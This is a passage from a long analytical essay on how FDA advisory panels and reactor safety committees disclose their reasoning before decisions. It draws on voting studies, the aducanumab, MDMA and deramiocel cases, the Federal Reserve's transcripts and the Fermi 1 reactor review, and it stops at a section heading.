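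The FDA became more selective about convening advisory committees. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021, and the number of meetings with votes on new drugs fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. An earlier study by Daval's team, summarized in Craven's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (2022), found that 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 had gone to a panel, compared with 6% in 2021. The share had previously risen from 32.8% in 2001–2005 to 41.4% in 2006–2010, according to McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes*.

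Daval and colleagues found no trend in how often the FDA agreed with its panels, although agreement dipped to 73% in 2014. As meetings became rarer, agreement should have risen if the FDA had mainly dropped the panels likely to oppose it, or fallen if it had mainly dropped the easy cases. The lack of a trend is weak evidence against either explanation, since the two effects could cancel out.

The decline in panel meetings matters more for disclosure than how often the FDA agrees with its panels. Even before the FDA moved in 2025 to drop panels on individual drugs, the public saw no briefing documents before the great majority of approvals. Craven reports that the FDA also doesn't usually explain why it has approved a drug against its panel's advice. It did explain its approval of aducanumab.

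Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of what affects drug approvals besides the trial evidence. They found only one, by Lavertu and Weimer (2011), that was designed to estimate the effect of panel votes. It covered 1997 to 2006 and accounted for the FDA's choice of whether to convene a panel. The FDA was more likely to approve a drug, and approved it faster, when a larger share of panel members voted for it.

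This is better evidence of influence than a simple count, but a good drug tends to win votes and would also impress the FDA's own reviewers. Statistical controls can adjust only for the part of a drug's quality that researchers can measure.

### What changed when members voted at the same time

The FDA's switch to simultaneous voting in August 2007 gives firmer evidence about the panels themselves. Before that, members voted one after another and gave their reasons as they voted, so the last to vote had heard everyone else.

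Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how often members had followed the votes before theirs. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But only 9% of the sequential votes were herd votes, because members who already agreed with the earlier votes had no reason to change their own. Temporary members were more likely to herd than regular ones.

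*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines the transcripts of 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the switch and 26% after it. After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and membership, the estimated fall was from 45% to 32%.

They attribute more than half of that fall to the discussion before the vote. They measured the breadth of each discussion with software that places words with similar meanings close together, and found that discussions became broader after the switch. Members also directed more of their questions to one another and shared the speaking time more equally. The researchers' explanation is that members who can't see how the specialists vote before casting their own votes have to ask them what they think.

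The recommendations may have improved too. Under the old procedure, panels endorsed 70 drugs that the FDA approved, and the manufacturer or the FDA later withdrew 6 of them for safety or effectiveness reasons. Under the new procedure, the figure was 5 of 145. Of the drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of 43 reviewed under the old procedure later received one, compared with 6 of 68 under the new one. Panels endorsed about the same share of drugs as before, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

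Safety problems had also had less time to emerge in the newer drugs. In a model that allowed for this, newer drugs still had fewer new boxed warnings, but there was no significant change in withdrawals or in upgrades to existing warnings. The bigger weakness is that every panel switched at once, which left no comparison group. In September 2007 Congress gave the FDA new powers over drug safety, which could have changed how it labeled drugs at approval.

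*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analyzed votes by a heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. This seems to contradict the idea of herding, but the analysis included only meetings with a dissenting vote, so it would have excluded any meeting where herding made the vote unanimous.

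The researchers who studied the switch advise committees to share information freely but hold back judgments until everyone has voted. Their advice supports giving FDA panel members the data on a drug before the staff's opinion of it, though the researchers didn't test that.

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, built a mathematical model of how panel members learn from presenters' answers and fitted it to meetings from 2007 to 2020. They then used it to simulate panels with half the time for questions, or none. Accuracy generally fell a good deal, which suggests that questioning the company and the FDA's reviewers adds much to what members learn from the documents.

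The accuracy estimates come from the model, so they are less convincing than a comparison with how the drugs turned out would be. If they are roughly right, though, posting a safety argument online without letting anyone question its authors would lose much of the value of a panel.

### Whether the briefing documents contain news

A document can help outsiders challenge a decision only if it contains something they don't already know. Share prices are a test of whether the FDA's documents do, because investors have a strong incentive to read them quickly.

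The first time the FDA posted them, the agency's questions about a multiple sclerosis drug drove Immunex's shares down by about 9% in a day. The panel then voted unanimously that the drug worked in some forms of the disease, according to BioCentury's *Post-mortem on Immunex panel disclosure*. Later reactions were sometimes much larger:

- Sarepta's shares fell 44% in April 2016 after the FDA posted revised documents on eteplirsen, its drug for a muscle-wasting disease, as Powers (2016), in *FDA briefing docs suggest nearly foregone conclusion in eteplirsen review*, reported.
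- Biogen's rose 44% on the documents for aducanumab, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*.
- Reata's fell 38% in December 2021, two days before its panel met, as Serebrov (2021), in *Adcom could be a hard sell for Reata*, reported.

These examples show that some documents contain important news and that investors can misjudge what will follow. The aducanumab panel voted almost unanimously against the drug. The eteplirsen panel also voted no, as investors had feared, but the head of the FDA's drug center overruled her reviewers and the agency approved the drug. Because journalists write about the dramatic cases, the examples don't show how much a typical document moves the price.

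A larger study looks at trading before the documents become public. In *Informed Options Trading Before FDA Approves Drugs May Be Growing Problem* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), three finance researchers describe their analysis of 319 panel meetings from 1997 to 2017. They recovered the dates when companies and FDA staff created their reports, usually a month or so before the meeting, and then looked for unusual trading in options, which let people bet on a share price with relatively little money.

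Options trading was unusually heavy before about 32% of the meetings, and the direction of the bets predicted how the panel would vote. Some of those traders could have been reading newly posted documents, but trading also rose, though by less, around the dates the reports were created, when only insiders could have seen them. This second increase was larger for the FDA's reports than for the companies', which makes sense because investors have usually heard some of a company's trial results already but not the reviewers' opinion of them.

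The study can't identify the traders, and skilled analysts could account for some of the pattern. Still, the results suggest that the FDA staff's document contains new information. They also suggest another drawback of giving it to panel members weeks before everyone else, since people with early access have time to profit from it.

None of this shows that early readers find mistakes. Investors want to know whether a drug will be approved, and they can learn that from a document's tone without checking its tables.

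### Who the members are and what they say swayed them

Members' spoken explanations of their votes are some evidence of what persuades them. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read 990 such explanations from the FDA's cancer drug panel between 2008 and 2022. They found only 92 (9.3%) in which a member struggled to answer yes or no.

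The most common reason for difficulty, given in 28 of the 92 statements, was an unconvincing analysis that the company had devised after seeing its data. In another 23, members mentioned patients who had no good treatment. Concern for these patients was most frequent among members who reluctantly voted in favor, while doubts about the after-the-fact analyses were most frequent among those who reluctantly voted against.

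Members had trouble about 4% of the time when the FDA asked whether it should approve a drug, and about 9% of the time when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Only three people said they had deferred to colleagues, far fewer than would be expected if 9% of votes were herd votes. But the herding figure is based on votes from before 2007, and people may not notice or admit that they are following others.

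Greenberg and colleagues list no category for comments from the public. One person who voted yes with hesitation had hoped to hear from patients in the audience who had used the drug in the way under discussion. Forrest and colleagues report that Zhang's team found no association between public speakers' views and whether the FDA agreed with its panel. That finding doesn't show whether the speakers had influenced the panel. No study here measures how often an outsider's objection changes a vote, which would be the most direct evidence on whether early disclosure works.

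The FDA also influences what a panel hears by choosing who sits on it. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that temporary members, whom the agency adds for particular meetings, made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. If the FDA picked them to get the answer it wanted, they should agree with the agency more often than permanent members do. The temporary members' majority view matched the FDA's later action at 77 meetings, compared with 71 for the permanent members, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

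Temporary and permanent members differed more clearly in the direction of their disagreement. When temporary members disagreed with the FDA, they favored putting the drug on the market or keeping it there in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for permanent members. The numbers are small, and temporary members may lean that way because they treat patients with the disease. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced and talkative members of device panels were among the most likely to oppose the majority. A panel with many newcomers might therefore hear less dissent.

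Most research on conflicts of interest has examined the committees' scientific members. A study of 82 meetings of the cancer panel, included in the review by Forrest and colleagues, found no significant link between members' financial ties and their votes. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, October 2026) describes a study by Genevieve Kanter and Toni Mankowitz of the members who represent patients and consumers. It covered nearly 240 voting meetings that 12 committees held between 2013 and 2022.

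At almost 40% of those meetings, at least one of these representatives had active ties to an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the group's funders included the company whose product was under review. The representatives often hadn't disclosed the ties, and the FDA has no procedure for publishing them even when it knows about them. Such ties were especially common on the nervous system panel, where 89% of meetings had a consumer representative from an industry-funded group.

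Kanter and Mankowitz's figures don't show that the money changed any votes. A typical meeting has one patient representative and one consumer representative among about 15 voters, so they seldom decide the result. They could have a larger effect on the discussion, because other members may treat them as speaking for people with no financial interest. The public can't judge that effect if the funding stays hidden, even if the FDA posts the scientific papers early.

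### The Federal Reserve and the reactor committee

The best natural experiment on publicity comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. For years its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed that nobody kept the full record. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years.

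In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared the discussions before and after members knew that the public would eventually read their words. Members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposal on interest rates once they knew. This is close to what Stasavage's model of public debate predicts.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used text analysis software in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) and found a more mixed result. They expected newer members to react most strongly because they still had reputations to make. These members covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee discussed the economy, as if they had prepared harder, but they took less part in the debate on the interest rate and stayed closer to the chairman's line. Hansen, McMahon and Prat also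 measured how much members' remarks influenced what others said later, and concluded that the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

Prat's earlier theory emphasized the harm that publicity can do, but his evidence mildly favored publicity. However, the interest-rate committee makes decisions instead of giving advice, and no outsider could use a five-year-old transcript to correct a decision. The experiment therefore shows how a permanent record affects the people who speak, but not whether early publication catches mistakes. It also confirms that a delay of several years isn't enough to make people talk as they would in private.

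There appears to be no count for the ACRS comparable to those for FDA panels. One would be harder to make because an ACRS letter can contain several recommendations of different importance and has no vote to compare with the decision. But the letters and the staff's replies are available, so a researcher could record which recommendations the agency accepted and whether the final license reflected them.

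Such a count would still miss problems that the staff fixed after an early conversation with committee members, before there was any letter.

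## Three FDA cases: aducanumab, MDMA and deramiocel

Nobody has counted how often an outsider's objection changes an FDA decision, so the closest thing to direct evidence is the history of individual products. Aducanumab, MDMA and deramiocel strained the panel process far more than Moderna's flu vaccine did. In each case, FDA staff published serious doubts, a panel voted heavily against the product, and people with a great deal at stake disputed the evidence in public.

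| | Aducanumab | MDMA-assisted therapy | Deramiocel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Alzheimer's disease | Post-traumatic stress disorder | Duchenne muscular dystrophy |
| Briefing documents public | November 4, 2020 | May 31, 2024 | By July 27, 2026 |
| Panel met | November 6, 2020 | June 4, 2024 | July 29, 2026 |
| Main vote on effectiveness | 0 yes, 10 no, 1 uncertain | 2 yes, 9 no | 3 yes, 9 no |
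| FDA's decision | Approved June 7, 2021 | Refused August 9, 2024 | Refused November 20, 2026 |

These three applications each concerned a serious illness with few good treatments and drew far more attention than most, so they are better evidence of what early disclosure can achieve than of what it usually achieves.

### Aducanumab: an approval on different grounds

Biogen developed aducanumab to clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. In October, after analyzing more of the data, it announced that one of them had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% less over 18 months than patients on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, which had the same design, the high-dose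 group did slightly worse than the placebo group.

The FDA and Biogen presented this evidence to the panel in a joint briefing document. The agency's neuroscience office largely accepted Biogen's view that the successful trial was persuasive and that the other trial's failure could be explained. Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the application, disagreed. In a review that the FDA attached as an appendix, he concluded that the evidence as a whole did not support the high dose and that Biogen needed to run another trial. The document sent Biogen's shares up 44%, evidently because investors paid more attention to the main text than to the appendix.

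The panel sided with Massie. One member, Caleb Alexander, said the statistical review and the rest of the FDA's presentation were like a television with its sound and picture out of sync. Eight of the eleven members voted that the successful trial, on its own, was not strong evidence that the drug worked. One voted that it was, and two were uncertain. When the FDA asked whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence in light of everything else, ten voted no and none voted yes.

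Up to this point, pre-decision disclosure had worked well. Massie had been given months and all the data, and by publishing his review the FDA gave outsiders some of that advantage. If it had kept the review internal, the panel would have heard from a company and an agency in near agreement. In December 2020 Public Citizen also cited the joint document as a sign that the agency had worked too closely with Biogen, and asked the health department's inspector general to investigate.

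The FDA then gave aducanumab accelerated approval on grounds that the panel had not considered. It reasoned that the drug cleared amyloid plaque and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The panel had voted on a related question, whether the drug affected the biology of the disease (five yes, none no, six uncertain). But an FDA official had told the members that the agency was not using amyloid as a stand-in for a benefit to patients. Outsiders therefore had little reason to debate, before the decision, whether clearing plaque was likely to help patients.

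In December 2022 investigators for two House committees reported that the FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months and then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks. They also criticized the joint briefing document and the agency's unusually close contact with the company.

The case failed the last of the four conditions for an argument to be open to challenge. Officials were still free to change course, and they did, but nobody outside the agency could test their new reasoning. The agency had already extended its review by three months, and it could have posted that reasoning and taken comments for a few weeks without much further delay.

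The new reasoning was reasonable. Two later antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. But reasonable arguments still benefit from criticism, and critics raised many objections once they saw this one. Three panel members resigned in protest. The FDA narrowed the drug's label about a month after approval, and in April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage of it to patients in clinical trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024. Medicare could draw on the whole published record, including the panel's objections, for its separate decision, so early disclosure may help a later decision-maker even when the first one decides on other grounds.

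### MDMA: critics who didn't need the briefing documents

Lykos Therapeutics asked the FDA to approve MDMA (ecstasy), combined with psychotherapy, as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In the second of its two main trials, average symptom scores on an 80-point scale fell by 23.7 points among people given MDMA with therapy and by 14.8 among those given a placebo with therapy.

But participants could usually tell whether they had taken MDMA or a placebo. In that trial, 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group guessed correctly. People who know they have received the promising treatment may feel better, or report feeling better, for that reason alone. FDA staff discussed this problem in their briefing document, as well as doubts about how long the benefits lasted and gaps in the safety records. For example, Lykos had not systematically recorded effects such as euphoria,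 and the agency needed those data to judge how likely people were to abuse the drug.

Outside critics used the comment docket and the public hearing to describe how some of the therapists had behaved, which trial summaries don't reveal. A participant in an earlier Canadian trial had accused one of her therapists of sexual assault, and the trial's sponsor had acknowledged an ethical violation in 2019. The critics also alleged that therapists in the later trials had encouraged participants to report good results and play down bad ones, and some of them called the movement around the therapy a cult.

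The two-day rule hardly affected these critics, who had followed the published trials for years and talked to participants. Some had petitioned the FDA in April. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a nonprofit that assesses the value of treatments, had also raised concerns about the trials in a draft report ten weeks before the hearing. Someone who already knows the subject can use a short comment period much better than a statistician who has to start with the documents.

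Supporters of the therapy disputed much of this. In February 2025 the *New York Times* reported that several of the critical speakers had not disclosed their ties to Psymposia, an activist group opposed to the commercialization of psychedelics, and had not backed up their claims of systematic wrongdoing. The evidence is stronger for unethical conduct at the Canadian site, which led a journal to retract three papers on earlier MDMA trials within days of the FDA's decision. Pressure on participants in the main trials is harder to establish, and ICER could not determine how common it had been.

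A public hearing is a poor place to settle such a dispute. Nobody cross-examines the speakers. The FDA encourages them to disclose financial ties, but they may not mention that they belong to a campaign. The panel heard these accusations alongside moving accounts from people who said MDMA had helped them, and the members had to decide within hours how much of each to believe.

They voted 9–2 that Lykos had not shown the treatment to be effective, and 10–1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA refused approval in August 2024 and asked for another large trial. Lykos said the agency raised much the same issues in its letter as the panel had.

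It is hard to tell how much the critics contributed to that result. The staff's document gave the panel enough reasons to vote no, and the problems with blinding and durability were enough to explain the agency's request for a new trial, even without the misconduct claims. The clearest test of outside criticism would be a case in which FDA staff favored a product, an outsider found a flaw they had missed, and that flaw determined the decision. Here, everyone except the company and its supporters was pushing the agency in the same direction.

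### Deramiocel in 2025: a letter and a reply

Deramiocel went through both kinds of disclosure. It consists of cells grown from donated hearts, and doctors infuse it every three months. Capricor, a small company in San Diego, developed it for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that affects about one boy in 3,500 and gradually destroys muscle, including the heart.

Capricor's first application, in December 2024, relied on a trial called HOPE-2 and its follow-up study. The company had planned to enroll 84 patients in HOPE-2 but stopped at 20. It also changed the method of analysis after seeing the results. Using the original method, FDA staff found no statistically significant effect on the main measure or any secondary measure.

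The FDA had planned to take the deramiocel application to a panel in July 2025, but Vinay Prasad canceled the meeting, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. On July 9 the agency sent Capricor a complete response letter instead, which it didn't publish until September. Capricor Therapeutics (2025) complained that it had received no advance notice, then published its reply to the FDA. In an excerpt that CGTLive (2025) quoted, the company maintained that the agency had identified the main deficiency "in error".

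Readers could now compare the FDA's reasons with the company's rebuttal, which is more than the public usually gets after a refusal. But the FDA had decided two months earlier, so it was too late for an outside cardiologist who thought either side had misread the heart scans to tell the agency before it acted.

The letter could still be useful for the next decision, because Capricor had a larger trial, HOPE-3, under way and could apply again. Anyone who read the letter in September could see that the FDA distrusted analyses a company had devised after a trial. Disclosure after one decision can therefore inform the public before the next, at least after a refusal, which the company can ask the agency to revisit.

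### Whether rejection letters can replace panels

In the same month, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, argued that such letters made panels on individual drugs redundant. He told two audiences that the agency "would like to get away" from those panels. He told KFF Health News that they took a tremendous amount of work for companies and the FDA, and were useful mainly because they let the public see how the agency worked. The FDA had just begun publishing its rejection letters, with a batch of 89 that September, and would now release new ones as it sent them. He thought this offered similar transparency for much less effort.

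Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest, replied that the agency uses a letter to explain why it has rejected an application, while at a panel meeting it tells people, "Here's what we're thinking of doing and we'd love your input before we decide." Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, found Tidmarsh's reasoning hard to follow. He said people inside the agency benefit from hearing other experts before they make up their minds. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said outside experts might ask something that neither the company nor the FDA had thought of.

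Lurie and Califf have the stronger argument, because Tidmarsh treated panels as a way to inform the public and overlooked what the FDA might learn from them. A simpler objection is that the FDA doesn't issue such letters when it approves a drug. Aducanumab, which was approved in June 2021, would not have received one, and wrongful approvals are harder to reverse than wrongful rejections.

*FDA Advisory Committees* (2025), in Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills News*, makes a related point. The letters contain the FDA's own thinking, while a panel discussion adds outside views. The newsletter and the former officials still welcomed the publication of the letters, and the FDA can publish letters and hold panels too.

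Tidmarsh's other, better idea was for committees to discuss general questions that affect many companies, such as how to measure whether a Duchenne drug works. When FDA staff reviewed Capricor's second application, they wrote that nobody had established how much a treatment must slow the decline in heart function before patients benefit. A panel discussion of that question before Capricor designed HOPE-3 might have helped everyone involved, but the panel could not have predicted how Capricor would later analyze the trial.

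The FDA had already cut back on advisory committee meetings by the time Tidmarsh spoke. KFF Health News reported that it had held seven since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, compared with 22 in the same period of 2024. Worst Pills, Best Pills News counted 38 meetings in all of 2024 and 11 from January to November 6, 2025, with two more scheduled. The change of administration and large staff cuts could explain some of the drop. Genevieve Kanter, who studies the committees, said that people had assumed the drop was temporary until they heard Tidmarsh.

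### Deramiocel in 2026: two patients and four plans

HOPE-3 compared deramiocel with a placebo in 106 boys and young men for a year. Its main measure was a test of arm and hand function, scored from 0 to 42. A secondary measure was the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps with each beat. In December 2025 Capricor announced that the trial had succeeded on both, with 54% slower progression of muscle disease, according to BioSpace's *Capricor Heads Back to FDA With Pivotal Results for DMD Cardiomyopathy Therapy*. In March 2026 the FDA set aside its rejection letter and resumed the review because of the new data, NeurologyLive (2026) reported.

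This time the agency convened a panel. FDA staff wrote in the briefing document that HOPE-3 had failed on both measures, and that Capricor had reached a different result by changing its statistical analysis plan. Researchers write such a plan to commit to their methods before they see the results, so that they can't choose whichever method makes the treatment look best. Capricor produced two new versions after the blinded part of the trial had ended. It finished the last one on November 24, 2025, the day before it learned which patients had received deramiocel.

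The staff reran the main analysis under each version. They also tested the effect of two rules about missing data that appeared to be new. The rules changed the results of only two patients, both in the placebo group. One had left the trial because of a side effect, and the company assigned him the worst score any patient had recorded. The other had improved after taking a prohibited medicine, and the company discarded his later scores.

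Each p-value below is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if deramiocel had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Analysis of arm function | p-value with all available data | p-value after changing the two patients' data |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, July 2022 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Second plan, September 2025 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
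| Third plan, November 2025 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Capricor's final report, February 2026 | – | 0.029 |

An outsider can see the problem without the patient records. The result is significant only in the last two rows, and in the third row it depends on how the company handled two of the 106 patients in its analysis. Under the original plan, patients on deramiocel lost 0.66 points less than patients on placebo, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.45 points worse to 1.77 points better. The difference in ejection fraction was practically zero.

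The staff also doubted that the trial had stayed blind. Allergic-type reactions occurred in 22 of 53 patients on deramiocel and 8 of 52 on placebo. Someone who guessed each patient's treatment from those reactions alone would have been right for 66 of the 105 patients, or 63%. Participants in the MDMA trial had a much stronger clue to their treatment, but this one could still have helped someone choose a favorable analysis before the official unblinding.

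Capricor had submitted its own briefing document, with supporting results from two earlier versions of the plan. The FDA staff's document responded that those analyses did not follow the plans as written. At the meeting, Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, said that parts of the FDA's document were "so hard to reconcile with what actually occurred". She objected to the staff's use of an unfinished statistical plan, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

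She had a point, though it does not rescue the trial. In one passage the staff presented the worst-score rule as a change in the November 2025 plan. But their own timeline lists the same rule in a version from December 2023, a year and a half before the blinded part of the trial ended. Capricor had sent that version to the FDA, yet the staff's main table of results has no column for it. Any careful reader could have noticed this and asked what results the 2023 version would have given. This shows how publishing an analysis exposes the regulator, as well as the company, to challenge.

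According to the FDA's *Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee July 29, 2026 Meeting Announcement* (2026), speakers had to register by July 15, and comments had to arrive by July 20 to reach the panel. As with the flu vaccine, the public could not read the documents until both deadlines had passed. The documents appear to have come out between the close of trading on Friday, July 24, and the opening on Monday, July 27, judging by the 70% fall in Capricor's shares over that weekend. The docket closed on Tuesday, and the panel met on Wednesday.

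The size of the fall suggests that the document contained important new information. Investors had known since December that Capricor considered the trial a success, but evidently not how much that conclusion depended on the revised plans. Without a panel, they and the patients' families might have learned this only from a second rejection letter or after an approval.

Patients, relatives and doctors spoke at the hearing, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Thank You for Raising Your Voices* (2026). The committee voted 9–3 that the trial did not provide substantial evidence that deramiocel worked for heart disease in Duchenne patients. Barrie (2026) reported in *FDA AdCom shuns Capricor’s DMD cell therapy amid data dispute* that some members called the data "fragile".

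The FDA had asked the panel about the heart, even though Capricor had designed the trial around arm function. RARE Daily's *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Against Effectiveness of Capricor’s Duchenne Cell Therapy* (2026) noted that the panel considered a narrower use than the company had proposed. Given the staff's figures, a vote on arm function would probably have had the same result.

During the 2025 debate, Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, told KFF Health News that a panel could have worked through Capricor's application in a calmer and less political atmosphere than the exchange of letters. The July session did not turn out that way. AJMC (2026) called it chaotic, and *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026) called it contentious. But it was more informative than the letters because each side had to answer the other in front of people who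 understood statistics.

### The second refusal

After the vote, Capricor asked the FDA to approve deramiocel for arm weakness instead of heart disease. It submitted results from the trial's second year and more analyses of arm function. Every patient received deramiocel in the second year, and everyone knew it, so those results could not replace the comparison with a placebo. The agency moved its deadline from August 22 to November 22, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on Deramiocel* (2026).

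The FDA does not seem to have held a second panel on the new request. It refused approval on November 20 and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", according to Wu (2026), *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. In its public statement, the agency listed after-the-fact changes to the statistical plan, breaches of the blinding procedures and other departures from trial rules. It concluded that nobody could repair the damage, according to 范 (2026), *裘馨氏症細胞療法 FDA拒准上市*. Capricor stood by its data.

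The FDA's staff had already raised the first two of these problems in the panel's papers. They described the changes to the plan and reported that Capricor's approved blinding plan assigned the statistical work to an outside contractor, but that the company had moved it in-house in October 2023. They also reported that the rules required two specialists to read each heart scan, with a third to settle disagreements, but that Capricor used only one specialist's readings because of a problem transferring images.

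In July, however, the staff drew a milder conclusion. They treated Capricor's revised analyses as exploratory and ran their own on the same data, which suggests they still considered the data usable. They also disclosed that inspections of the company were under way and that the details about blinding came from a preliminary look at its records. By November the agency had decided the data themselves were unreliable. The panel had therefore seen much of the evidence for the accusation, but it never heard the final accusation or the completed inspection findings.

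This resembles the aducanumab case, although the decision went the other way. In both cases the panel voted, the company sent more material, and the FDA reached a final position that outsiders had not been able to examine. A refusal on new grounds does less damage than an approval, but it can be unfair to the company, and the public has no good way to judge who is right. In early December Capricor complained that the FDA had described a regulatory letter the company never received (Corbit, 2026, *A Letter That Never Arrived*). At a panel meeting, someone could have asked both sides about the letter.

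The panel had voted on a different use of the product, before the second-year results arrived and before the inspectors had finished. But pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026) presented the outcome as the agency taking its panel's advice, and a study of how often the agency and its panels agree would count it as a match.

The FDA judged deramiocel once without a panel and once with one, but the two rounds don't isolate the panel's effect because the evidence also changed. In 2025 the FDA was judging a trial of 20 patients, and in 2026 it was judging HOPE-3, a 106-patient trial that had different flaws. It refused approval both times, so the panel made no visible difference to the result. The two rounds are better evidence about what the public could learn and when. People learned the FDA's objections two months after the 2025 decision, but could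 read most of its 2026 objections almost four months before that year's decision.

### Hand-picked panels, and the committees' return

The FDA held fewer committee meetings in 2025, while its commissioner, Marty Makary, convened what he called expert panels on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone therapy for menopause. He considered the traditional committees bureaucratic, slow, expensive and often subject to conflicts of interest. In 2022 he had called it "a slap in the face to science" when the agency approved COVID-19 boosters for younger teenagers without consulting its vaccine committee.

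Diana Zuckerman, who runs a nonprofit research center and has taken part in hundreds of committee meetings, compares advisory committees with the FDA's expert panels in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* (2025). A committee typically meets for about eight hours, while an expert panel lasted about two. For the panels, the FDA picked 8 to 12 speakers who mostly seemed to agree with the commissioner, released no written evidence, and took no questions or comments from the public.

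The panel on hormone therapy met in July 2025, and its members recommended removing the boxed warnings from the drugs. Health officials announced in November that they would do so. Zuckerman reports that panel members cited studies that were outdated, too small or done in rodents, and that nobody in the room challenged them. The format met none of the four conditions well. People could watch the argument, but they had no documents to check it against and no way to respond, and the commissioner had made his view clear beforehand.

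The FDA described these events as occasions for "individual experts" to offer recommendations, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News. That wording probably matters legally because the open-committee law covers groups that advise an agency collectively, not people who each give their own opinion.

Zuckerman writes that some committee members appear not to have read the papers, that the FDA sometimes seems to choose members to get the answer it wants, and that companies recruit and train patients to speak at hearings. Many members have told her they voted for products of doubtful value because they didn't want to look indifferent to patients' suffering. If that is common, the audience at a public meeting can push votes toward approval, as the experiments on accountability would predict, although the panels on MDMA and deramiocel resisted that pressure.

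Committees began to review individual products again in 2026. The vaccine committee considered Moderna's flu shot in June. The panel that voted on deramiocel on July 29 was scheduled to discuss Replimune's melanoma treatment the next day (FDA, *2026 Meeting Materials, Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee*, 2026). By September Makary no longer led the agency. On September 30 its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, announced a nationwide drive to recruit scientific members and consumer representatives for the committees. In the announcement, the FDA (2026) called the committees "a cornerstone" of its regulatory process. A year earlier, the head of its drug center had called meetings on individual drugs redundant.

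Who sits on the committees may matter as much as how often they meet. On July 23 another panel considered four peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers had made popular. Three years earlier, the FDA had barred specialized pharmacies from making them because of safety concerns. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that narrow majorities recommended lifting the restrictions despite a lack of solid evidence that the peptides were safe or worked. He described the outcome as a victory for the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

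## Three reactor cases: Fermi 1, NuScale and Kemmerer

Unlike Capricor's critics, who could read the FDA staff's views, people who lived near a planned reactor in Michigan in 1956 could not read the reactor committee's views. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, withheld the committee's letter. Congress responded with the rule that makes the committee's letters public today. The committee reviewed NuScale's small reactor in 2020 and TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in 2025 under that rule.

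### Fermi 1: what the committee doubted

A group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, wanted to build Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It would be a fast breeder, a reactor that makes at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool it.

The historians George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker tell the story in *Insuring Against Catastrophe* and the chapters that follow it. The closest thing to a prototype was a much smaller reactor in Idaho, part of whose core melted during an experiment in November 1955. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction slows as the core gets hotter. Under some conditions the chain reaction in the Idaho reactor had sped up instead, apparently because the fuel rods bowed in the heat.

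The committee sent the AEC its letter on June 6, 1956. It had three main technical worries:

- Fermi 1 might have the same instability as the Idaho reactor.
- If the core melted, the accident might break open the containment building.
- Melted fuel might fall to the bottom of the vessel and collect into a mass that could restart the chain reaction.

The members objected that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They had seen no facts or calculations showing that it would be unsafe, but they doubted that the necessary experiments would be finished before the planned start of operation, around 1960.

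The committee members all approved the letter, but they weren't equally worried. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on the project, told the AEC's staff that he was about 95% confident the experiments would settle the questions, while some colleagues were only 50% confident. The published letter would not have shown this range, which is a weakness of letters written by consensus.

### How the letter got out

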